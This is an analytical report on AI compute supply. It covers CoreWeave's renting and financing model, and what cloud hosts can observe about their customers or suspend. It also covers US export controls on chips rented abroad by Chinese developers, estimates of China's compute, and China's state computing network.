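Buying would cost far more at the outset. Epoch AI puts the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion, including the buildings, for the computing power of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 1,000 would cost $50 million, nearly two years' rent at $3 an hour each, and the owner would still have to pay for electricity and staff. A developer that needs the chips for only a few months saves a lot by renting if a host will accept such a short contract. A one-year commitment at the same rent would cost $26 million.

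### Does renting help newcomers?

Renting chips makes it much easier to start developing AI, but does much less to help a newcomer reach the frontier. A well-funded start-up can afford to train a substantial model on rented chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. In a month, 1,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁴ operations, more than it took to train BLOOM. The same cluster would take about ten months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using more than 1,700 times as much compute as that cluster provides.

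Even the smaller amounts of compute can be hard to get. Customers who had committed in advance provided 98% of the revenue of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, in the first quarter of 2026. The other 2% was about $42 million, which at $3 an hour per GPU would rent only about 6,400 GPUs for the quarter. This does not measure all the compute available to newcomers, because they can sign commitments too, and other neoclouds may sell more of their capacity by the hour.

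CoreWeave's growth in customer numbers is weak evidence that the market is opening up. The company reports that its cloud customers increased by about 150% in 2025, and that new customers accounted for 62% of its revenue growth, or about $680 million, in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But its second-largest customer paid about $416 million that quarter, and had provided less than a tenth of revenue a year before. If CoreWeave counted that customer as new, it could account for most of the $680 million.

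CoreWeave's largest known tenants are established AI companies. In its third-quarter 2025 results, CoreWeave listed a contract with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion and put OpenAI's total commitments at up to $22.4 billion. Together these equalled about two-thirds of its backlog at the time. A neocloud can therefore spread the ownership of chips more widely without spreading their use.

CoreWeave also has some choice over who gets its chips. Agrawal told investors that several customers wanted each GPU it brought online, and that the company gave priority to strategically important deals, new customers and attractive returns. A start-up with an interesting product might benefit from that policy, or it might lose to a larger company that offered to reserve ten times as much capacity for five years.

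Managed inference is a more promising route for small companies. CoreWeave runs a model for the customer, which pays for the text the model processes or generates instead of renting whole machines. Grammarly, which makes writing software, uses the service. Annualised sales under contract rose from $1 million to more than $100 million within months of the launch, and CoreWeave expected at least $250 million by the end of 2026. That would still be less than 2% of the annualised revenue it expected by then. The service is also more useful to companies that want to use or adapt an existing model than to those trying to build a new one.

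### Nvidia as supplier and investor

CoreWeave uses only Nvidia GPUs because its customers' contracts require them. Nvidia also bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares in January 2026, and *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* (Gerut, 2026) puts its stake in the company at close to 13%. Critics of such deals argue that a chipmaker that funds its own customers makes demand for its chips look stronger than it is.

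The $2 billion seems likely to have a limited effect on CoreWeave. It is about 5% of the company's planned capital spending for 2026, and customers have signed contracts for many times that amount. Nvidia's wider plans could matter more. In August it announced that it would work with four large investment firms, including Blackstone and BlackRock, to mobilise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's GPUs but also design competing chips, so Nvidia has a reason to finance neoclouds, which can help create large customers that have no chips of their own to sell.

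Nvidia's power over supply probably matters more to CoreWeave than Nvidia's stake in the company. CoreWeave has no long-term contract guaranteeing it a quantity of components. It buys through individual orders, and the suppliers set the delivery times. In a shortage, Nvidia could decide which neoclouds grow by choosing whose orders to fill first. Early access to new chips is valuable to a company that rents them out, and CoreWeave reported that it was the first cloud company to get a Vera Rubin system, Nvidia's newest, running.

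### When credit tightens

Hyperscalers can use their other large businesses to pay for much of their construction, although Alphabet's capital spending now exceeds its operating cash flow. CoreWeave has to raise most of its construction money from outside the company. Its shares lost more than 40% of their value in October 2026 amid fears of an AI bubble, according to trend.at's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026). In November Agrawal ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates.

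CoreWeave kept its building plans, raised the low end of its 2026 capital spending forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion, and turned to other sources of money. Dina reports that the company was preparing a loan tied to customer contracts at an expected interest rate of 7–7.5%, about half the yield on its unsecured bonds. CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) argues that customers are becoming a main source of finance alongside lenders.

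The way neoclouds finance their clusters favours large customers. Lenders charge less when the contract behind a loan is long and the customer has a strong credit rating, and a customer with billions in cash can pay for a cluster before it is built. A start-up can rarely offer such a contract or pay in advance. If credit became much tighter, neoclouds would probably keep building for their biggest customers and drop the capacity they had hoped to sell to smaller ones.

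There is some evidence against that prediction. In August CoreWeave closed a loan that, for the first time, was partly backed by shorter contracts, even though it priced the loan in one of the worst weeks of the year for credit markets. Agrawal said the loan would help CoreWeave serve businesses that want shorter terms. But one loan in a year of very strong demand does not show that lenders would accept shorter contracts in a slump, when those contracts would be the first to lapse.

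### What a host can see

CoreWeave can learn more about a customer's work when it provides managed services than when it rents out bare machines. A customer that rents bare machines installs its own software, while CoreWeave keeps the hardware running. In a managed service, CoreWeave's software does part of the work, so it has to handle some of the customer's information.

| Service | What the host normally sees | What it normally does not see |
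|---|---|---|
| Bare machines | Who signed the contract and who pays, number of chips, power use, hardware faults, volume of network traffic | The model, its training data and its purpose |
| Hosted experiment tracking | Also the settings and results that the customer records | Weights and data that the customer keeps elsewhere |
| Managed inference | Also which model runs and how heavily, and potentially the questions and answers | What the customer does with the answers |

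A company that rents out bare machines could make a good guess that a customer was training a large model, because thousands of chips would work in step for weeks and exchange a lot of data. It could not tell from this activity whether the model was meant to design drugs or malicious software. The company's engineers have physical access to the machines and might be able to read unencrypted data, but a customer can encrypt its storage and traffic, and recent Nvidia chips can also protect data while they process it.

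CoreWeave gained a closer view of AI development in May 2025, when it bought Weights & Biases, whose software lets developers record and compare their training runs. By August 2026 the software had tracked more than a billion runs, though most must have been small experiments, and some customers use it on chips owned by other companies. An auditor could learn much more from such records than from power readings, since the records can include a model's size and how its performance changed during training. But they contain only what the developer chooses to log, and a developer with something to hide could use its own software.

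According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft rents out neoclouds' chips to its own customers. The neocloud knows that Microsoft is paying, but may not know whose model is running. CoreWeave's accounts attribute about 9% of first-quarter revenue to customers outside the United States, but this is based on the address in the contract, and the users may be elsewhere. Not knowing who or where the users are also complicates export controls on foreign tenants.

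### What a host can stop

Cloud companies' standard terms generally let them suspend a customer that does not pay, breaks the acceptable use rules or endangers the network. Large tenants negotiate their own contracts, which may restrict these rights or require notice. Suspension is technically simple. A host can disconnect rented machines, and with managed inference it can also block a single model or user without interrupting the customer's other work. Proposed identity checks would give hosts more reasons to refuse or suspend customers, but the checks alone would not show what a model is for.

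CoreWeave would have strong financial reasons not to suspend a big customer. If it cut off the customer that provided 45% of its revenue, it could lose the income that repays its loans, and it might owe damages if the contract did not allow the suspension. A small customer that pays by the hour has no such protection, and in a sold-out market CoreWeave could quickly rent the same chips to someone else. CoreWeave would therefore be most willing to suspend the customers whose models are least likely to be at the frontier.

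Other companies have some power over the same machines. CoreWeave warns investors that it does not always control the generators in its leased buildings, and that after a power cut it may have to rely on the landlord and the utility to restore electricity. If a CoreWeave subsidiary defaulted on its loans, the lenders could take it over, along with its chips. They would probably want to keep the cluster running, because the customer's payments are their best chance of getting their money back.

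## Export controls and Chinese developers that rent chips abroad

US export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, but until November 2026 they did not stop those companies from renting restricted chips in other countries. Estimates of how much compute Chinese developers rent range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, and the true figure is probably near the low end of that range. Since 19 November 2026, US law has required a licence for chips sent to data centres abroad that serve large Chinese customers. The new rule does not seem to cover chips inside the United States.

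### How the controls work

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology to foreign people or places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for AI chips and issues the licences. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

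A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence to go to China. The threshold is lower for chips with high performance for their size, because a designer could otherwise avoid the rule by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Officials refuse nearly all licence applications under a "presumption of denial", but under case-by-case review an exporter that meets certain conditions has a real chance of approval.

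The rules also depend on who is buying. China is in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply controlled chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in either place, even if the buyer is somewhere else. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) gives Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as examples. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore needs a licence for chips that an independent Malaysian company might be able to buy without one.

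American law continues to apply after a chip leaves the United States. A foreign owner may need a licence to send the chip to a third country, or to change its user or purpose within the same country. The foreign direct product rule also covers items that foreign companies make with American technology, so the United States can forbid Taiwan's TSMC to make advanced chips for Huawei. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and extended the rule to more chipmaking equipment in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).

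### From the A100 ban to the H200 licences

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes the aim as making it harder for China to develop or run AI models at scale. The original rule covered only chips that also exchanged data above a set speed, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped that test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which extended the controls to the slower versions. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does far fewer calculations per second than an H100 but has fast memory, so it is better suited to inference than to training.

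In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some advanced models. Close allies faced few limits. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that each country in the second tier, such as Switzerland or Saudi Arabia, could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. That is about 50,000 H100s, or a fourteenth of the computing power at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site. A country could double its allowance by adopting controls like America's. It could also get around the cap by working with cloud companies vetted by the US government, which would have given American hyperscalers a large advantage over local owners.

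The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes how this caused confusion about the headquarters test, which the rule had moved from one part of the regulations to another. Some exporters may have concluded that the test had lapsed. Quartz (2026) cites a Reuters report on whether Chinese AI companies used the gap to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

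On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that the test had applied all along. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* (2026), data centres that had received chips without a valid licence could keep using them until further notice.

Policy on direct sales to China moved in the other direction. In April 2025 the administration required a licence to sell the H20 there, but in July it said it would grant them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. China then blocked H20 imports. McGuire thinks this was probably a tactic to get better chips. On 8 December 2025 the administration did announce that it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

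BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's more powerful B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both limits. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply and have the chips tested in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Licences reportedly allow each customer at most 75,000 chips.

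| Chip | TPP | Can a Chinese company import it? | Could it rent one abroad before November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | With a licence | Yes |
| H200 | about 15,800 | With a licence, case by case | Yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | No | Yes |

### Renting a chip instead of importing it

The last column of the table follows from how BIS used to define an export. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that nothing has left the country if a foreign customer uses software on a host's machine but cannot download it and receives no controlled technology. By the same logic, a developer in Beijing that rents a chip in Malaysia sends instructions and receives results, but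 does not import the chip.

Chinese companies have openly used this freedom. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, notes that Alibaba and ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so together they provide the computing power of about 34,000 H100s, or nearly half of the reported H200 limit for one customer. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026) describes a deal in which ByteDance also used a cloud partner to expand in Malaysia.

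BIS changed the law in November 2026 to restrict the supply of chips, without banning renting itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking.

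The threshold is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, so Tencent's Japanese contract is about 45 times the threshold. A host cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several sites that operate as one system, because the rule counts their combined capacity. But a hundred unconnected data centres with 750 H100s each could all stay below the threshold and together supply 75,000 H100s. They would be poorly suited to training a large model but might work for inference.

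The rule also covers chips that hosts already own. If a Malaysian company bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, it needs a licence for the change of use, even though the chips haven't moved or changed owner. Data centres that already served such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, understandably, since hosts had BIS's own opinions to rely on. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

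The same rule formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged these countries to have a higher than normal risk of chip diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian neocloud therefore faces a delay that Microsoft or Google does not, which may increase the American-owned share of the country's AI compute.

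Chinese developers can probably still rent chips in the United States. The licence requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas. BIS describes the target as "data centers in third countries" in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). If so, a Chinese company could rent 15,000 B200s without a licence in Texas but not in Japan. This difference is odd, but it has some logic, because American officials have more power over a Texan host than over a Japanese one.

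### Bills on remote access and chip location

A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to remote access. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the bill has passed the House, but it has not become law. The bill could matter even after the November rule because it could cover chips in the United States, and because a later administration can withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

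The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). It would not require them to check their customers, and they have little reason to report suspicions about customers they profit from.

Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips to keep them out of prohibited places, but those bills were still pending in November 2026. A server at a known location can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes less than four milliseconds, the chip must be less than 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. This check would help catch smugglers,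 but it would not stop Chinese developers from renting chips abroad, because rented chips are where their owners say they are.

### How much compute Chinese developers rent

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese developers rent, and the companies may not know either. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) found no sign that providers share such figures with the US government. BIS gave no figure when it issued the November rule (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

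King therefore estimates a range. For the upper end, King starts with Epoch AI's world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents and subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds, which leaves about 16 million. US frontier developers use about 5 million of those. After a closer look at smaller buyers, King lowers the remaining 11 million to about 9 million.

That figure is an upper limit on what anyone could rent, so it is a poor guide to how much Chinese customers do rent. Even as a limit it is probably too high, because King does not seem to have subtracted the chips that hyperscalers use for their own products, such as Google's advertising, or those that were not yet running at the end of 2025.

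The lower end, about 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from adding up the rentals that journalists have reported. It leaves out unreported deals, but it could also be too high if some of the reported capacity is not yet in use. King thinks the true figure is likely near this end, and cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that came to about 1 million. The two lower estimates are close, but they probably draw on much of the same reporting, so their agreement only mildly supports either.

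### Imports, domestic chips and smuggling

Rented compute adds to what Chinese companies hold at home. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It put this at roughly a quarter of what China had acquired legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic total of about 1.2 million. Its median estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000, because many smugglers are never caught.

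| Source of compute, around the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips | about 1.2 million | – |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 670,000 to 1 million | up to 9 million in theory |

King calculates that even the low estimate for renting would raise China's AI compute by more than 60%, but the calculation leaves out smuggled chips. With Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips added to the 1.2 million, 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would be an increase of about 36%. A chip bought for a data centre in Malaysia could also fall into either category. It counts as rented if it stays there and serves a Chinese customer, and as smuggled if someone ships it to Shenzhen.

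The three rows add up to between 2.5 million and 2.9 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's compute, one from a count of chips and one from the needs of Chinese AI models. The second, by Corvino, came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the first, and the two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. Corvino admits that the second method involves a lot of guessing and that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The match with the table is even weaker evidence, because the chip count may not treat rented chips the same way the table does.

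China's domestic production of AI chips is also uncertain. McGuire cites estimates for 2025 that range from 200,000 chips, according to the Commerce Department, to 400,000, according to people familiar with Huawei's plans. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performed 60% as well as an H100, so even 400,000 of them would match only 240,000 H100s. Some of these chips also use silicon dies made by TSMC. It illicitly produced nearly three million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, so it is unclear how many China's own factories can make.

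Huawei's chips may supply more of China's compute than Nvidia's do and still be a tiny share of the world's. Under McGuire's more generous assumptions, Huawei made about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and will make 2% as much in 2027. A Chinese developer that loses its rented foreign chips therefore cannot easily replace them at home.

Large imports of H200s could give Chinese developers more compute than renting has. McGuire warned that importing three million in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. In his example, four companies get 750,000 chips each, ten times the reported limit of 75,000 per customer. At that limit, importing three million would take forty customers. If the limit holds, the four companies could import 300,000 in total, which is less than half of what Chinese developers already rent by King's lower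 estimate.

### Does renting defeat the controls?

Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the Cloud Security Act with John Moolenaar, says that China is "simply renting what they can't buy". Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. The strongest part of their case is that a rented chip performs the same calculations as an owned one, and when training ends the developer can download the finished weights and run them elsewhere. Drawbacks such as distance and the risk of losing the contract did not deter Alibaba or ByteDance. Military users might be more reluctant to put secret work on a foreign company's machines, though Carnegie counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that have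 sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds.

Whether renting defeats the controls as a whole is less clear. If Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 1 million H100-equivalents in total, that is about 40–60% of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. King projects that the compute China owns in 2026 will be less than 5% of what the United States owns. Renting has narrowed the gap with the United States but has not come close to closing it, and Chinese developers would have little need to rent if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

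Defenders of renting argue that it keeps the chips where the United States can see who uses them and cut off their access. The United States has less control over chips exported to China. BIS requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their customers so that no blacklisted company gets remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). But American officials can do little to check whether buyers in China comply, and they cannot take back a chip once it is there.

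The United States has seen very little of what happens on rented chips. Hosts had no general duty to disclose who their customers were, and a customer can hide its parent company behind a subsidiary or a reseller. American authorities suspect that Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and its agents checked Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police in June 2025, but the criminal inquiry was still going on in November 2026. If officials who visit a data centre cannot quickly establish where its chips have gone, they will find it even harder to establish what a tenant is doing with them.

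How easily the United States can cut off a tenant depends largely on who owns and runs the data centre. It can give orders to Amazon or Microsoft, but American companies operated less than half of the foreign projects that Richardson and colleagues catalogued, even by value. If the host is Malaysian or Japanese, the main way the United States can apply pressure is by withholding future chips. That is a serious threat to a company that must keep buying new hardware to stay competitive, but much less so to one willing to run its existing chips until they wear out.

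Before November 2026, the United States lacked a clear legal basis for ordering hosts to disconnect Chinese customers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said that remote access was not an export. By then, many Chinese customers had reserved capacity for five to seven years. A host that disconnects them now may have to show that American law excuses it from its contract. Disconnecting a customer also stops only future work and cannot recover a model that the customer has already trained and copied.

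The argument for American reach therefore seems to me to support licensing rentals more than leaving them alone. With licences, officials would learn who the large tenants are and could attach conditions, such as a limit on how many chips each may use. If BIS refuses nearly every application, it will lose that view of Chinese developers' work, and the developers will have more reason to smuggle chips, which nobody can monitor or disconnect. The developers would still lose a lot of compute, because smugglers could not quickly replace 670,000 H100-equivalents. Which effect is larger will depend on how BIS treats the applications it receives before the February deadline.

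Congress may get better figures on China's chips, data centres and computing capacity from a new annual government report. Two senators proposed the report in August 2026, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). It would also track attempts to evade export controls.

### China's draft controls

Chinese developers that run models abroad may soon need permission from their own government too. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers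 would also be exempt under the draft, and future open-source exports would have simpler licensing.

A Chinese developer that copied a restricted model to rented machines in Malaysia could therefore need a Chinese licence for the model and an American one for the chips. If it instead served Malaysian customers from a data centre in China, it would not need a licence for the model. So the draft, much like BIS in 2009, does not treat use over a network as an export.

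## China's state-owned computing network

China's government is trying to link the country's AI data centres, whoever owns them, into one national network. State telecom companies run much of the network, but private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent dominate Chinese AI. In 2025, many data centres built under a government programme were using only 20–30% of their capacity, while Tencent could not buy enough chips. An official monitoring system covers about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity. It records where the capacity is and how much of it is in use, but apparently not which models are being trained on it.

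### Who owns the machines

The central government controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, which own data centres and the fibre that connects them. Local governments have paid for other data centres, often to attract business to poorer provinces. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which are private, buy chips for their own models and products and rent some out through their cloud businesses. Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says that these private companies dominate the field and that the national network may give the state telecom companies a chance to take a central role (quoted in Tomás, *China’s reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*).

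"Chinese compute" in most estimates therefore does not mean government-owned compute. Official totals don't show the state's share either. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts the country's "intelligent computing capacity", meaning capacity suited to AI, at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, 2.8 times as much as a year before. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second. The total equals about 2.2 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, or half that if they count 8-bit operations. Xinhua does not say which they count or break the total down by owner.

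It is unclear whether Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, counts as state-owned. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists Huawei as the owner of the chips and estimates that the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s in August 2026, about a ninth of New Carlisle's. Huawei says its employees own the company through a trade union committee. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke's *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019) argues that employees have only a contractual right to share in profits. It says Huawei could be regarded as effectively state-owned if the committee works like other Chinese trade unions, which answer to the Communist Party.

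Whether Huawei's site at Horinger counts as state or private is disputed, and the answer depends on the distinction Hart and Moore drew between receiving income from an asset and controlling it. Huawei's employees clearly receive income. It is less clear who could overrule its managers, who decide day to day what the chips at Horinger run. I would count the site as private because no public evidence shows that officials allocate its capacity, but a table with only "state" and "private" columns will misdescribe it either way.

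### Linking the data centres

The "East Data, West Computing" programme began in 2022. Most customers are in eastern China, where land and electricity are expensive, while the west has plenty of both. Xinhua reports that renewable electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that data centres there can use outside air for cooling nearly ten months a year, and that a signal takes no more than 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies also had a presence in the region.

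The programme directs construction to eight regional hubs, which contain ten clusters of data centres. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the hubs had more than 80% of the country's AI computing capacity by March 2026. This figure measures how geographically concentrated the machines are and does not measure how many organisations own them.

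The national integrated computing network is meant to let customers use these data centres as easily as they use electricity. Under the industry ministry's plan for the network's regional nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a company with spare chips registers with a regional service centre and receives a unique code for its capacity. A customer tells the service centre what it needs, and software there searches for suitable chips and a network route to them. Resellers can also register to handle sales and make sure jobs run.

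The ministry's earlier action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, specifies that each code should show the capacity's owner, industry, location, type and specification. It aims to connect nearly all the country's "public" computing through common standards by 2028. "Public" seems to mean open to outside customers, because the plan also refers to leading companies' public computing resources. If so, Alibaba would connect the chips it rents out but could leave out the chips its own researchers use.

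The physical links are well advanced. Xinhua counts more than 70 fast connections between major hubs and other regions, and the news site Huanqiu reports that data can travel between the eight hubs within about 20 milliseconds. That is fast enough for a chatbot, but it does not allow distant data centres to work as one large training cluster. For a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights, one full set of updates is 200 gigabytes, which would take four seconds to send over a link of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. Training normally requires such an exchange at every step. In a large cluster of H100s, each chip typically has its own link of that speed, so the chips can divide up the updates and finish much sooner. The network is therefore better suited to distributing many separate jobs than to combining sites for one very large job, unless developers use training methods that need fewer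 exchanges.

The network is probably most useful to small customers. Xinhua reports that the national marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers, and Huanqiu describes a small Beijing weather-forecasting company that uses a related network of supercomputers. The government does not intend to assign every computing job itself. China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, said in June 2026 that market forces would play the decisive role.

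### The two-trillion-yuan plan

A much larger state programme may follow. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported on 9 June 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres, and domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology, including the AI chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, with some from bank loans and private capital. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was in early discussions and the details could change.

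China had apparently not announced the plan's adoption by early December. Xinhua's long September report on the network mentions the five-year plan for 2026–2030 and an April decision that made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, but it doesn't mention a 2-trillion-yuan budget.

Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected the same amount of investment, about 2 trillion yuan over five years, when they issued guidelines on data infrastructure in January 2025. The two figures may not cover the same spending, though. The 2025 figure was a forecast of all the investment the policy would bring about, while Bloomberg's excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

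Spread evenly, the plan would provide 400 billion yuan, or about $59 billion, a year. That is five times what Tencent invested in 2025, but only slightly more than Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger imply a cost of about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the plan's $295 billion would buy 3.7 million H100-equivalents. This is a rough guide at best, because some of the money would go to networks and newer chips should cost less for the same computing power. Epoch AI's cost estimates also rise almost exactly in line with Horinger's power capacity, so they probably reflect a general rule rather than Huawei's actual prices.

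The plan would increase the state's share of China's compute if private companies did not expand as quickly. It would also give Huawei and other domestic chipmakers a large, guaranteed market. According to Bloomberg, it is unclear how the state network and the private companies' own data centres would work together.

### Why so many data centres were underused

According to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, a 2025 Reuters investigation found that many of China's data centres were idle or running at 20–30% of capacity, though that range is not a national average. A centre with 1,000 chips running at 25% of capacity does the work of 250 fully used chips, so raising its use to 50% would double its output without adding chips.

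Weak demand was one cause. Companies had built data centres expecting government agencies and state-owned companies to buy the computing power, but too few did. Many western sites also missed the programme's 20-millisecond target for delay, which made them unattractive for services that need a fast response.

Another cause was the mixture of chips. Nvidia's GPUs work with its CUDA software and Huawei's Ascend chips with a rival system called CANN, so a customer cannot simply move a program from one to the other. A network may have 5,000 free chips in a distant province that a customer cannot use because its program was written for the other system. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), from CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, still listed incompatible hardware, slow networks and poor matching of supply to demand as constraints in April 2026.

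Officials also had to meet national targets. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set numerical goals for each year to 2025, but officials can meet a capacity goal by installing chips that nobody uses. Some newer targets cover use as well as capacity. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) calls for 100 exaflops of AI capacity by 2027 and more than 10,000 companies that use computing power.

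The NDRC responded by tightening its reviews and banning small computing projects funded by local authorities. New projects needed purchase contracts and had to meet minimum levels of use. Companies and officials abandoned more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. The contract requirement resembles CoreWeave's practice of finding a customer before it builds. CoreWeave's lenders require this, but in China the planning agency had to impose it, after many centres were already half empty.

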